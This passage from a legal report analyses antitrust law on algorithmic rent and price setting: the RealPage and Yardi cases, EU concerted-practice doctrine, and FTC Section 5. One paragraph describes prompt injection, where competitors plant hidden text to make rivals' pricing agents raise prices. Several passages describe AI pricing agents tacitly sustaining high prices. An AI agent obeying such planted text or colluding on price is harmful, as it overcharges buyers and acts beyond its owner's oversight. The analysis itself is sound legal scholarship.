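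Some landlords also settled with the states. Greystar and LivCor each agreed to pay nine states $7 million. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that the court entered LivCor's judgment in June. MLex's *Pinnacle Property settles US antitrust claims with DOJ, states over rental prices* (2026) reports that Pinnacle settled with the DOJ and states.

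RealPage's own settlement covers only the Justice Department's claims. RealPage argued that the settlement left the states with nothing to sue over, and the states asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In the week of 2 October 2026, the court refused to dismiss the states' case, so nine states (Illinois, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Massachusetts, Minnesota, North Carolina, Oregon and Tennessee) can still try to prove that RealPage broke the law.

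Kentucky and New Jersey have brought their own cases. Kentucky's claim of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy survived a motion to dismiss in February 2026, according to *Kentucky AG beats RealPage, landlords' motion to dismiss US antitrust claims* (Vickers, 2026). In *Platkin v. RealPage*, Arleo (2026) dismissed some of New Jersey's claims and kept others. The antitrust claims survived against RealPage and all but one of the landlords because those landlords had allegedly given up most of their pricing decisions to RealPage, according to *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* (Koenig, 2026). Crenshaw had doubted that the landlords' delegation was complete enough for the per se rule, but a complaint can survive a motion to dismiss with less delegation than that.

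The private settlements limit what some of these governments can recover. In July 2026 the Tennessee court held that the attorneys general of Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey, Washington and the District of Columbia may seek fines and injunctions. It barred claims on behalf of their residents because the private settlements had already resolved them, as Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals* reports. The District's jury trial was set for 29 March 2027, but a judge has cancelled that date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

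### What RealPage must change

The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) is a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce as an order. The department filed it on 24 November 2025. Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* on 19 May 2026 that the judge had signed it. RealPage admits nothing and pays no damages. The decree lasts seven years, though the department can end it after four.

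Under its main rule, the software may use the landlord's own data and public information to generate a rent, but not other landlords' non-public data. There are narrow exceptions. For example, the software may use another owner's records for a building that has less than two years of its own, but only if the building's owner has no comparable building and the records come from a different metropolitan area. RealPage may also keep using some survey data that it collected before 30 September 2024.

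RealPage may still train its models on competitors' confidential data if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force. A database copy that is at least 16 months old automatically meets the second condition, since only about 7 per cent of American leases run for more than a year. But the only model RealPage may train on competitors' rents is the one that predicts renewals after the landlord has approved an offer.

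The decree also bars models trained on competitors' data from detecting differences between places within the country, except that the three existing AIRM models may distinguish one state from another. The Justice Department reasoned that a statewide pattern is unlikely to help landlords in one city coordinate, because states tend to be larger than the local markets in which landlords compete.

The limits on age and geography address different risks. Year-old records are of little use for enforcing a high price. But demand may change slowly, so in the duopoly example, a tool trained on both sellers' old records could still work out the demand formula and calculate that a price of 6 maximises their joint profit. The geographic limit makes this harder because the tool cannot learn how customers in one town behave.

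A monitor chosen by the department, appointed by the court and paid by RealPage will check whether RealPage complies. The monitor serves for three years, and the department can extend the term by up to 18 months. The monitor may inspect the source code, plain-language descriptions of the algorithms and documents about how RealPage trains its models. The monitor reports to the department at least once a year, but the reports are generally confidential, so landlords and renters may not learn what the inspections found.

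The two sides describe the settlement differently. Stephen Weissman, a lawyer for RealPage, said the department had agreed to "bless the legality" of changes to RealPage's products (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*). The department told the court that the decree fully resolves its concerns, despite criticism from a group that favours stronger enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). Weissman's phrase goes too far if it means that a court has found the new products lawful, because the judge only had to decide whether the settlement was in the public interest. The decree also does not count as evidence for or against RealPage in private lawsuits, and it lets the department seek further remedies within five years if this one proves inadequate.

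### Software that reads only public rents

Most of the decree's data rules would not affect an agent that uses only public prices. The decree treats information as public if the general public can readily access it, including asking rents, discounts and availability on a building's website. Under a similar but more explicit definition in the Willow Bridge settlement, information does not become non-public merely because a company sells it by subscription (Justice Department, 2026). A landlord could therefore buy a daily feed of every advertised rent in its city and let an agent respond to it.

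Several terms about software design would still matter, because they apply whatever data the software uses:

- Any automatic acceptance must follow limits that the individual landlord has set.
- If the software limits daily price changes, it must limit increases and decreases by the same percentage.
- The software may not artificially reduce the number of units it aims to lease.
- When a floor plan reaches its target occupancy, the rule that then raises the rent may use only that building's own information.
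- RealPage may not discourage landlords from overriding recommendations or reward them for accepting.

Another term deals with the hard floor by requiring that landlords be able to let recommendations fall as far below the market range as they may rise above it. In the duopoly example, suppose each tool may now go 10 per cent below the other seller's price. Starting from 6, both recommend 5.4, then 4.86, 4.37 and about 4.09, close to the competitive price of 4. The term works here because each tool calculates the best price for a single round. A patient agent that predicted retaliation would stay at 6 even if it could go lower.

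The decree also bars RealPage from using the same "synthetic curve" for competing owners in one metropolitan area. A synthetic curve is an estimate of demand or supply that RealPage may use when a building has too little history, and it is made without any landlord's transaction records or other non-public data. The department wanted to prevent a shared curve from leading competitors to price alike, even without shared secrets. But the decree does not require RealPage to give competitors different trained models or limit how closely their recommendations may match. It would therefore leave much of the risk that Cao and Hu found in a shared model.

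None of these terms would stop two sellers' separate agents from reaching high prices without an agreement, which is the hard case. The decree binds RealPage and those acting with it. Even a company that voluntarily adopted all the decree's terms could tell its agent to maximise long-run profit, watch advertised prices and respond to any price cut. The rules on overrides would have little effect if the owner never wanted to override the agent's prices.

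The *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina, defines competitively sensitive information to include a landlord's software settings, as the RealPage decree does. LivCor would therefore be sharing sensitive information if it told a competitor how it had configured its pricing tool, even if it disclosed no rents. The definition does not bind other companies, but it suggests that enforcers would take it seriously if owners told each other how they instruct their pricing agents.

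### What Yardi's source code showed

Yardi sells a competing product called Revenue IQ, formerly RENTmaximizer. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (December 2024), a federal court in Washington state let a renters' complaint proceed and, unlike Crenshaw, applied the per se rule to the allegations. The renters alleged that landlords had agreed among themselves to give Yardi their rental information, use its software and follow its recommendations, with a shared understanding that the recommended rents would exceed competitive rents. The court relied on *Interstate Circuit*, the 1939 film case, for the rule that competitors can form an agreement by accepting an invitation to join a common scheme.

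Renters in California made similar allegations under state law in *Mach v. Yardi Systems*. They described a "give to get" deal in which each landlord supplied confidential data in return for recommendations based on other landlords' data. Judge Michael Markman let the case proceed on much the same grounds as in *Duffy*. The parties then agreed that discovery would first examine whether and how Yardi's software used its clients' data to make recommendations to other clients, and Yardi gave the renters its source code.

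On 6 October 2025 Markman granted judgment to Yardi and two landlords without a trial. In the order, attached to the Alameda County Superior Court's *[Proposed] Final Judgment*, Markman found that Revenue IQ could not use the data one landlord entered to recommend rents to another. The software did use other buildings' rents, but a landlord typically chose three to five comparable properties itself. Yardi collected some of their rents through callers who posed as prospective renters. Markman thought this looked like the "exact opposite" of a give-to-get scheme, since the landlords who answered the phone had not agreed to give Yardi anything.

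The renters also pointed to a feature that predicts how many units a building will have available in 30 days. It adjusts the building's own data using nationwide weights derived from aggregated data, including prices. Markman did not consider this sharing one landlord's confidential rents with another. The feature resembles what the RealPage decree permits, since a national pattern reveals little about a nearby competitor.

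The renters then argued that shared data was not essential, because the landlords had accepted Yardi's invitation to adopt the same algorithm and "beat the market". Markman rejected this too, finding licences between Yardi and each landlord but no agreement among the landlords. He drew on *Gibson*, which the Ninth Circuit had decided after the hearing, to hold that competitors do not break the law merely by using the same software. He added that without shared data the rule of reason would probably apply, and that proving market power across all rental housing in California would be exceptionally hard.

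The law firm blog Inside Class Actions calls *Mach* the first ruling on algorithmic price fixing at the summary judgment stage and suggests that vendors can defend themselves by disclosing early how their software uses data. This is good advice for a vendor that does not pool its clients' data. But source code can show which records the program can use, but not whether two landlords promised each other to follow its recommendations. It also cannot rule out high prices. In the duopoly example, two sellers that each chose the other as a comparable property could both stay at 6 without exchanging confidential records.

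In October 2026 the federal judge in *Duffy* largely denied Yardi's motion for summary judgment and opened discovery against the landlords. The two cases probably diverged more because of their theories of agreement than because of their statutes, since both federal and California law condemn price fixing among competitors per se. Under the 2024 *Duffy* ruling, landlords can conspire by accepting an invitation to use a tool and follow its advice, so a finding that the tool kept their data separate does not end the case. Markman read *Duffy* more narrowly and stressed that the landlords there had allegedly agreed to supply their data.

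The order of discovery may also have affected the outcome in *Mach*. The first phase concerned the software, yet Markman found no evidence of any agreement among the landlords. Landlords' emails or testimony would be a more natural place to look for such evidence, and the renters in *Duffy* can now seek both. If they find no evidence of an agreement, their case may end as *Mach* did.

### How far each case depends on shared data

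| Case | Present state | Role of shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Renters against RealPage, Tennessee | Complaint survived under the rule of reason; settled | The judge's strongest reason for inferring an agreement |
| Justice Department against RealPage, North Carolina | Settled by consent decree | Central, but the department also challenged the software's design |
| Nine states against RealPage, North Carolina | Complaint survived; case continues | Central to the allegations |
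| New Jersey against RealPage | Antitrust claims survived against most defendants | Alleged handover of pricing decisions was also important |
| *Duffy v. Yardi* | Per se rule applied to the allegations; summary judgment largely denied | Alleged, along with an agreement to follow recommendations |
| *Mach v. Yardi* | Judgment for Yardi and two landlords | Its absence largely decided the case |

In the rulings for renters, courts have let claims go forward but have not found that any landlord or vendor fixed prices. *Mach* is the only case in the table with a final judgment on the evidence, and the defendants won. It is a state trial court's decision about one program, so other courts need not follow it.

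Vendors now have good reason to stop pooling confidential data, whether or not pooling was ever unlawful. RealPage must stop pooling it at runtime, its former co-defendants have accepted similar limits, and Yardi won by showing that its program did not pool data. As other vendors follow, renters will less often be able to use shared confidential data to help prove an agreement. They will more often face software that tracks and responds to advertised rents, which is lawful under most of the reasoning in these cases even if rents stay high.

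## How do the European Union and other jurisdictions treat coordination without contact?

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids businesses to restrict competition through agreements, decisions of trade associations or "concerted practices". Its first example is price fixing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the article alongside national authorities, and fines can reach 10 per cent of a firm's worldwide turnover.

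European law has a category that Section 1 lacks, the concerted practice, which is knowing coordination that falls short of an agreement. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has kept tacit collusion outside this category for fifty years, so the category is less suited than it looks to two sellers whose agents hold a price of 6 without a promise.

### Cooperation and adaptation

In its 1972 *Dyestuffs* judgment, the Court held that firms engage in a concerted practice when they do not quite reach an agreement but knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Parallel prices do not in themselves amount to a concerted practice, but they can be strong evidence of one if they create conditions that are abnormal for the market. Europe's main dye producers had raised their prices three times between 1964 and 1967, by largely uniform percentages and at almost the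 same time. They had announced the later increases in advance, so each could see how the others reacted before its own new price took effect. The Court thought this removed the main risk of raising prices, and it largely upheld the Commission's fines.

In *Suiker Unie* (1975), a case about sugar producers, the Court held that each firm must decide its own policy independently but may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do and what it expects them to do. It may not have direct or indirect contact with them that influences their behaviour or discloses its own plans. In the duopoly example, a seller that stays at 6 because it expects a cut to bring the price down to 4 is adapting to expected behaviour. Tacit collusion is therefore lawful under Article 101 as long as each seller's expectation comes from watching the market.

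Firms that have secretly talked can claim they were only watching the market, so the EU Court of Justice had to decide when parallel prices prove coordination. The Commission had found that about forty wood pulp producers coordinated the prices they announced to customers each quarter. In *Wood Pulp II* (1993), the Court held that parallel behaviour proves concertation, meaning contact or an understanding between firms, only if there is no other plausible explanation. Experts appointed by the Court offered one: buyers wanted to know prices early to limit their own risk, and news of each price spread quickly through buyers, shared sales agents and the trade press. The Court annulled the Commission's main findings.

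This standard makes it very hard to hold sellers liable for high prices set by independent pricing agents. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues and by Fish and colleagues, agents reached high prices without any contact, which is a plausible explanation for such prices in a real market. An authority would have to rule out that explanation for the market in question, perhaps by showing that the sellers' agents could not have reached such a price on their own.

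The Court also held in *Wood Pulp II* that announcing a price to customers does not in itself reduce a firm's uncertainty about what its rivals will do. The Commission has since taken a stricter view of announcements that commit a firm to nothing. In 2016, fourteen container shipping companies promised to stop announcing price increases that gave only the size of the change and that they could later withdraw. They also promised that any price they published would bind them as a maximum. The Commission accepted these promises without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. A price of 9 that an agent posts for two seconds at night, when nobody is buying, is more like these announcements than the pulp producers' quarterly prices.

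### Presuming that firms use what they learn

A concerted practice requires concertation, later behaviour on the market and a causal link between the two. In *Anic* (1999) the Court made the causal link easy to prove by presuming that firms which have concerted and stay active in the market take account of what they learned from each other. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) it applied this presumption to Dutch mobile operators that had met only once, to discuss cutting the commissions they paid to dealers.

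Firms bear the burden of rebutting the presumption. In the Third Circuit's baby food case, by contrast, the plaintiffs had to connect the exchanges of information to final prices.

### A message in a booking system

In 2016 the Court applied these rules to software in *Eturas*. Heinemann and Gebicka describe the case as the Court's first opportunity to specify how EU competition law applies to automated processes. EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas* reproduces the judgment.

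Eturas ran an online booking system that Lithuanian travel agencies licensed to sell package holidays on their own websites. The licence gave Eturas no power to change the agencies' prices. On 25 August 2009, its director emailed at least one agency, asking it to vote on whether to cut the online discount from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through the system's internal mail, saying that, in view of the agencies' wishes, online discounts would be capped at 3 per cent from 2 pm to help "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still offer bigger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps. Eight agencies then advertised discounts of 3 per cent.

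One agency reported the matter to Lithuania's Competition Council, which found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. The council imposed fines totalling 5 million litas (about €1.4 million) but did not fine the agency that had reported it. It reasoned that any agency that used the system without objecting could assume that the others would also limit their discounts. Some agencies said they had never read the message because the system brought in very little of their business. Others had sold nothing through it.

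The Court of Justice treated an agency's knowledge of the message and its response to it as separate questions. Sending a message does not by itself prove that the recipient ought to have known its contents, because firms accused of breaking competition law are presumed innocent. If other objective and consistent evidence also suggests that an agency knew of the message, a national court may presume that it knew from the day Eturas sent it. The agency must then have a realistic chance to rebut that presumption, for example by showing that it did not look at that part of the system until later.

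A court may presume that an agency took part in the concerted practice if the agency knew of the message. An agency that did not know of the message is not liable just because the cap applied to its bookings; there must be other evidence that it tacitly agreed.

An agency that knew of the cap could rebut the presumption by publicly distancing itself from the cap or reporting it to the authorities. In a normal cartel case, a firm would be expected to object clearly to the other participants. But the agencies could not tell who else had received the message, so the Court accepted that a clear objection to the system's administrator might be enough. An agency could also rebut the presumption with evidence that it had systematically given discounts above the cap.

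*Eturas* resembles *Interstate Circuit*, the American case in which a cinema manager sent one letter to eight film distributors. In both, a common business partner proposed a restriction and competitors went along with it. To go along, the distributors had to change the terms on which they supplied films, whereas a travel agency could become liable by reading a message and leaving its software unchanged.

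### What would an agent distance itself from?

A seller whose agent sees only posted prices has received no proposal, so it has nothing and nobody to object to. It could report its rival's price of 6 to an authority, but that price is lawful. The equivalent of giving discounts above the cap would be to systematically charge less than 6, and so give up the profit that *Suiker Unie* allows the seller to pursue. The duty to distance oneself therefore makes sense only after an earlier contact.

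Agents that read more than prices raise a harder problem. *Agentic AI*, by Prompers, Ford and colleagues, describes prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will process, such as tiny white text on a white web page. Competitors could knowingly plant such text to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. The agents would then receive something very like the Eturas message.

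In *Eturas*, a travel agency could escape liability by proving that it had not opened the message. A pricing agent opens everything it is given, and its logs may record that it did, even if no person at the firm saw the text. If the agent's reading counts as the firm's knowledge, the firm may have to rebut a presumption about a proposal that none of its staff had heard of, but if it does not count, a firm could avoid liability by leaving its correspondence to software. The Court did not face this question because people received the messages in that case. Heinemann and Gebicka point out that terms such as "meeting of the minds" refer to people within firms and are hard to apply to computer systems that need less and less human involvement.

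An owner could tell its agent to forward any message about future prices to an employee, who could object to the sender or report the message. The owner could also keep records showing that the agent's prices did not follow the proposal, which would serve the same purpose as the discounts above the cap in *Eturas*.

### The Commission's guidance and investigations

In its 2023 Horizontal Guidelines, which give general guidance on cooperation between competitors, the Commission says that a pricing practice that is illegal offline will probably be illegal online too (quoted by Prompers and colleagues). A firm also remains liable when an algorithm sets its prices, because it controls the algorithm as it controls an employee.

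The European Commission distinguishes uses of pricing software mainly by the data involved. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The new horizontal guidelines*, feeding publicly available data into pricing software is legal, but combining competitors' commercially sensitive information in one supplier's pricing tool that they can all access could amount to collusion. American courts have been moving towards much the same distinction in the hotel and rental cases.

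The law firm Mills & Reeve also reports that using an algorithm to execute a pricing rule is likely to fall under Article 101 even if the parties do not explicitly agree to align future prices. This makes more sense as a warning about rules that competitors share, because read literally it would also cover a shop that programs its own software to stay one euro below a rival. Under *Gibson*, the Las Vegas hotel case, two clients that knowingly used the same tool, programmed to charge 6 and drop to 4 after any price cut, would only be engaging in parallel conduct. A European authority could argue that clients who knew of the shared rule and accepted it were in the same position as the travel agencies in *Eturas*.

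None of this makes it unlawful for two independent agents to arrive at the same price. Prompers and colleagues state that purely parallel conduct, without an agreement or concerted practice, is not itself unlawful in Europe, but that it has always been difficult to distinguish from illegal signalling.

The Commission is nevertheless looking for cases. Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* reports that in July 2025 a senior official acknowledged several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing. Freshfields' *EU Steps Up on Algorithmic Pricing Cartels* identifies the official as Linsey McCallum, a deputy director-general of the Commission's competition department. Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* (2026) reports that by March 2026 the Commission had made none of these investigations public but was preparing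 a study of modern pricing and the risk of collusion.

McCallum also told a Washington conference that a large-scale exercise on pricing algorithms had picked up what looked like "some red flags", MLex reports, and that EU enforcers do not have to prove an agreement. That is correct, but without one they still have to prove a concerted practice. If the red flags are only unusual prices, they will not be enough under *Wood Pulp II* until investigators find some contact or rule out other explanations. The Commission's chief competition economist, Emanuele Tarantino, sounded less certain that the law is ready. MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says* quotes him as saying that the risk of agents colluding on their own initiative calls for "serious reflections".

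### Collective dominance

Article 102 of the same treaty forbids the abuse of a dominant position and does not require coordination between firms. Two or more independent firms can hold a dominant position together if they can act as one in the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), adopted on 3 September, confirm that this collective dominance can arise from tacit coordination alone, without an agreement or structural link.

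The conditions come mostly from a merger case. In 1999 the Commission blocked the British tour operator Airtours from buying its rival First Choice because it feared that the three large operators left in the market would tacitly limit the number of holidays they offered. The EU's lower court annulled that decision in *Airtours* (2002) because the Commission had not shown that such coordination would last. The court required that each firm be able to see what the others were doing, that a credible deterrent keep each firm from deviating, and that outside competitors and customers be unable to undo the results of the coordination. The Commission's guidelines also require that the firms be able to reach a common understanding of how the coordination works.

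The sellers in the duopoly example could meet all four conditions. They have the same costs and face the same demand, so a common price is easy to find, and each can see the other's price. No third seller competes with them, and their customers are too small to resist. The deterrent is a return to the price of 4. According to the European Commission, the prospect of normal competition can be a sufficient deterrent, and an authority need not prove that anyone made or carried out a threat.

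If the agents charge 6 only because they never learned that undercutting is profitable, nothing deters a price cut, so the deterrence condition fails and the sellers are not collectively dominant.

Even when the conditions are met, an authority has shown only dominance, which is lawful, and must still show an abuse. The new guidelines deal with exclusionary abuses, meaning conduct that shuts out competitors. Two agents holding a price of 6 do not shut anyone out, so the authority would have to argue that the price itself is unfair. The Court's usual test, from *United Brands* (1978), first compares the price with the cost of production and then examines whether the price is unfair in itself or compared with competing products. The test works badly in the example because the sellers have no costs, so a comparison with cost would make even the competitive price of 4 look excessive, and the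 only competing product also sells for 6.

The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that authorities have rarely enforced Article 102 against tacit coordination, but does not explain why. A large part of the reason is probably that an abuse is hard to prove. An authority that proved one would then have to decide what price the firms may charge, which is the objection Turner raised in the United States. Blocking a merger that would make coordination likely is also easier than breaking up coordination afterwards.

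Enforcement against collective dominance may become more common. According to White & Case's *European Commission softens its presumption-based approach in its final guidelines*, the final guidelines have an expanded chapter on the subject. In a footnote, the Commission suggests that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance because they can make tacit coordination possible in more complex markets. It also expects AI to make rivals' behaviour easier to observe, and third-party algorithms to help firms that differ from each other to coordinate. Lee's finding that mixing language models did not lower collusion on average offers some support for the latter. But algorithms make only the dominance easier to prove, and an authority would still have to show that the firms had abused it.

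### Powers that need no infringement

In the United Kingdom, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can open a market investigation, normally lasting up to 18 months, to decide whether any feature of a market harms competition. If it finds such a feature, it can order changes, including the sale of a business, without showing that anyone broke the law.

Its predecessor, the Competition Commission, used this power against tacit coordination in cement. In 2014 it concluded that the three largest producers in Great Britain were coordinating, although it did not find a cartel. It required one of them, Lafarge Tarmac, to sell a cement plant. It also restricted the publication of recent market data and banned general letters announcing price increases to customers. The last two measures left each producer free to set its own price but made its rivals' behaviour harder to predict.

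The CMA has considered using the power on software. In a March 2026 blog post, summarised by Paul, Weiss, it distinguished agents that follow reaction rules written by people from agents that learn to coordinate by themselves. It thought that cartel law might be hard to apply to the first, more predictable kind, because illegal collusion requires a common understanding between businesses, and it suggested market investigations as an alternative. The argument applies at least as well to agents that learn. A 2024 statute also lets the CMA test firms' algorithms directly.

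Germany adopted a similar power in November 2023, in section 32f of its Competition Act. After studying a sector, the Federal Cartel Office may declare that competition there is significantly and continuously disrupted, and then order remedies. The statute names uniform or coordinated behaviour as one possible source of disruption. The listed remedies include a ban on unilaterally disclosing information that encourages parallel behaviour. Section 32f comes closer to covering the conduct of two independent pricing agents than anything in Article 101 does.

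The German power is slow. The disruption must generally have lasted, or kept recurring, for three years and be likely to continue for another two, and the office may act only if its other powers seem insufficient. In the duopoly example, buyers could lose 28 a round for years before the office intervened. The British and German powers don't require proof of wrongdoing, but in exchange they neither punish sellers for past conduct nor compensate buyers.

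### Decisions elsewhere

The British case most like the American hotel litigation concerns only the sharing of data. In February 2026 the CMA began to investigate whether Hilton, IHG and Marriott shared competitively sensitive information through STR, an analytics tool owned by CoStar. The CMA's *Suspected anti-competitive conduct in relation to hotel accommodation services* (2026) scheduled information gathering until August and stressed that the authority had reached no view on whether anyone had broken the law. According to the CMA, sharing such information, even through a third party, reduces the uncertainty competitors normally have about how the others will act. This theory does not depend on the tool recommending a price, so if the case succeeds, a British hotel could be liable for exchanging data without having followed anyone's pricing advice.

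In an earlier British case, motor insurers could see one another's future pricing intentions through a shared tool. The commitments they gave show what a lawful exchange might look like. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, they undertook to share information less than six months old only if it was anonymous, aggregated across at least five insurers and already used in policies that brokers were selling. RealPage's American settlement requires training data to be older, at least 12 months, but does not require anonymity in this form.

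India's authorities have rejected a claim much like the one in *Meyer v. Kalanick*. A complainant alleged that Uber and its rival Ola helped drivers fix fares through the algorithms in their apps. The Competition Commission of India dismissed the complaint in 2018 because it found no agreement among the drivers to leave pricing to the platforms. The Supreme Court of India upheld that decision in 2020, reasoning that the drivers acted independently of one another. The shared algorithm and shared terms, which were enough for Judge Rakoff to let *Meyer* proceed, were not enough in India.

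Other authorities are still gathering information or have relied on different rules. Canada's Competition Bureau opened a public consultation on pricing algorithms in 2025, according to the G7's *2025 compendium of approaches to improving competition in digital markets* (2025). Paul, Weiss report that the Dutch and Italian authorities are investigating airlines' algorithmic pricing, and that Germany has prohibited a large online platform from using an algorithm to influence independent sellers' prices, as an abuse of the platform's dominance. That reasoning does not extend to two sellers that each run their own agent, because neither controls the other's prices.

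### The same two agents under American and European law

How far the two systems differ depends on what passes between the sellers.

| What passes between the sellers | United States, Section 1 | European Union, Article 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Only posted prices at which customers can buy | Lawful | Lawful, unless concertation is the only plausible explanation |
| Public announcements of future price increases | Not enough to infer a conspiracy in *Valspar* | Possible infringement, especially if the announcements bind nobody |
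| A private message from one seller about its future price, which the other reads without objecting | Evidence of an agreement, but a plaintiff must still show a shared commitment | Probably a concerted practice, unless the recipient rebuts the presumption |
| Confidential data from both, pooled in a tool that advises each | Complaint likely to survive, particularly if each knew the other took part | Possible collusion under the Horizontal Guidelines |

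European and US law treat pricing agents that see only posted prices the same way. European law becomes stricter as soon as one seller tells another something, because the second seller's silence can then count against it.

A private plaintiff in the United States must allege facts suggesting an agreement before obtaining an agent's instructions and logs, whereas the European Commission and the US Justice Department can demand such records while still deciding whether they have a case. If the records contain a message between the sellers, the Commission needs less additional proof than an American plaintiff would. If they contain only prices and an instruction to maximise profit, the Commission will have found no infringement of Article 101. A British or German authority could still order changes to the market, but only for the future.

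## Which American laws can reach high prices without proof of a conspiracy?

Buyers have no claim under Section 1 of the Sherman Act when two independent agents hold a price of 6 without any agreement. Two other federal provisions do not always require an agreement, and several states and cities have recently passed laws aimed at pricing software. Only Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act and New York's rental law come close to covering two sellers whose separate agents read nothing but public prices, and a federal court has blocked the relevant part of the New York law.

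### Unfair methods of competition

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which Congress passed in 1914, makes "unfair methods of competition" unlawful and directs the FTC to prevent them. Congress did not define the phrase. Section 5 covers everything that violates the Sherman Act and some conduct that doesn't, but how much more it covers is disputed. Only the FTC can enforce it, so buyers cannot sue under it for damages. The FTC can order a firm to stop, but it cannot fine the firm for a first violation.

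The least controversial use of this extra reach is against invitations to collude. If a seller proposes a price rise and its rival ignores the proposal, the two have made no agreement, so Section 1 does not apply. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, of making such an invitation in public. Its chief executive had told analysts on a conference call that Valassis would raise its prices and stop trying to win back market share, but would return to a price war if its only rival kept pursuing its customers. Valassis settled, so no court ruled on the theory.

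The Valassis announcement has the same structure as the threat in the duopoly example, where a seller charges 6 and drops to 4 after any price cut. An owner who told a rival that its agent prices this way would risk an FTC case even if the rival never replied. Two agents that only post prices at which customers can buy have not obviously invited anyone to do anything, so the FTC would need a broader theory of unfairness to challenge them.

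### The antiknock case

The FTC tried a broader theory against the makers of lead antiknock compounds, which refiners added to petrol. Only four firms made them. Ethyl and Du Pont were the largest, followed by PPG and Nalco. The FTC did not allege an agreement. It objected to three practices that each firm had adopted on its own, though not every firm used all three:

- quoting a delivered price that included transport, which made rivals' prices easy to compare;
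- giving customers more notice of price increases than their contracts required, which gave rivals time to match them;
- promising each customer the lowest price given to any other, which made a selective discount expensive.

The companies argued that, without an agreement, conduct violates Section 5 only if it is predatory or monopolistic. They relied on *Boise Cascade* (1980), in which the Ninth Circuit set aside an FTC order about plywood makers' delivered prices. The FTC (1983) responded by citing older cases, mostly about delivered pricing, which suggested that competitors could violate Section 5 even without a finding of an agreement. It ordered the companies to change their practices.

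Ethyl and Du Pont appealed, and in 1984 the Second Circuit set the order aside in a case lawyers usually call *Ethyl*. According to the opinion, which Midpage reproduces, the firms had acted independently and at different times, and the practices were neither restrictive nor predatory. Ethyl had begun using some of them when it had no competitors, so it could not have meant them to weaken competition. Customers also had their own reasons to want the practices. There was some competition in the market too. PPG and Nalco offered discounts, and the two larger firms responded with free services and flexible billing, according to the summary of the facts in Quimbee's *Ethyl Corp. v. Federal Trade Commission*.

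The court held that the FTC can call conduct in a concentrated industry unfair under Section 5 without proving an agreement, but only if it shows "at least some indicia of oppressiveness." Its two examples were evidence that the firm had an anticompetitive intent or purpose, and the absence of an independent legitimate business reason for the conduct. The judges worried that if the FTC could condemn any practice that happened to make prices easier to coordinate, firms could not know in advance what the law allowed.

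### An agent that its owner knows will keep prices high

Under *Ethyl*, a firm would probably not be liable merely for deploying a pricing agent that it knows, from its own tests or from published experiments, tends to settle on prices above the competitive level. A firm can know that high prices are likely without choosing the agent for that purpose, and it has ordinary reasons to automate its pricing, such as saving staff time and responding quickly to changes in demand.

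The FTC would do better to challenge a firm's choice of a particular setting. Fish and colleagues found that changing the ending of an agent's instructions clearly changed prices. Either ending would save a firm the same amount of staff time, so that saving cannot explain why a firm that tried both chose the one that kept prices higher. If a manager wrote that the firm chose it because the rival's agent would then stop cutting prices, the FTC would have evidence of purpose.

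The firm would reply that seeking more profit is a legitimate business reason. Whether that reply succeeds depends largely on what the court meant by an "independent" reason. In the duopoly example, a seller whose rival charges 4 earns 24 if it charges 6 and 32 if it also charges 4. Charging 6 is therefore more profitable only if the rival raises its price too, so the reason is hardly independent of the rival. But on that reading, every seller that raises its price in the hope that others will follow would violate Section 5, even though the Second Circuit accepted that parallel pricing in a concentrated market is lawful by itself. The test fits better when an agent has a feature whose only purpose is coordination. An example might be posting a price of 9 for two seconds at night.

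The FTC would also have to show that the feature reduced competition. The Second Circuit was not persuaded that the antiknock makers' practices had done so, because a market with four sellers might have had high prices anyway. Investigators could in principle rerun the AI agents without the feature and compare the prices, but they would need a realistic simulation of the market.

Section 5 could therefore reach two separate agents that use only public prices, but only if the FTC had evidence of why an owner chose a particular design. The FTC could then order the firm to remove that design feature without having to name a lawful price, which avoids one of the usual objections to banning tacit collusion.

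### The 2022 policy statement

In November 2022 the FTC adopted a policy statement that takes a wider view of Section 5 than *Ethyl* does. The agency had previously limited itself to a narrower set of cases, but it now said it would use its full authority against firms that gain an advantage by unfair tactics instead of competing on the merits. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, argued that in 1914 Congress had created new law for the agency to enforce, and that the agency had left this power unused for decades (Khan, in *FTC Chair Khan on the Enforcement Policy Regarding Unfair Methods of Competition*). The statement's examples of unfair conduct include invitations to collude and practices that facilitate tacit coordination. A pricing agent with a built-in rule for punishing price cuts could fall into the second category.

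The statement seems to be still in place, although the FTC leadership that wrote it has left. Under President Trump, the FTC has dropped several of the previous leadership's policies, and Heather, of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, urged it to revoke this one next. The Chamber's *Section 5 of the FTC Act* (2026) still opposed the statement in April, arguing that vague criteria raise compliance costs and discourage legitimate competition.

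A policy statement describes the cases the FTC may bring, but it does not bind courts. Since 2024, federal judges have also stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. A firm accused of deploying a coordinating agent could appeal to the Second Circuit if it did business there, where *Ethyl* would be the precedent.

### Monopolisation

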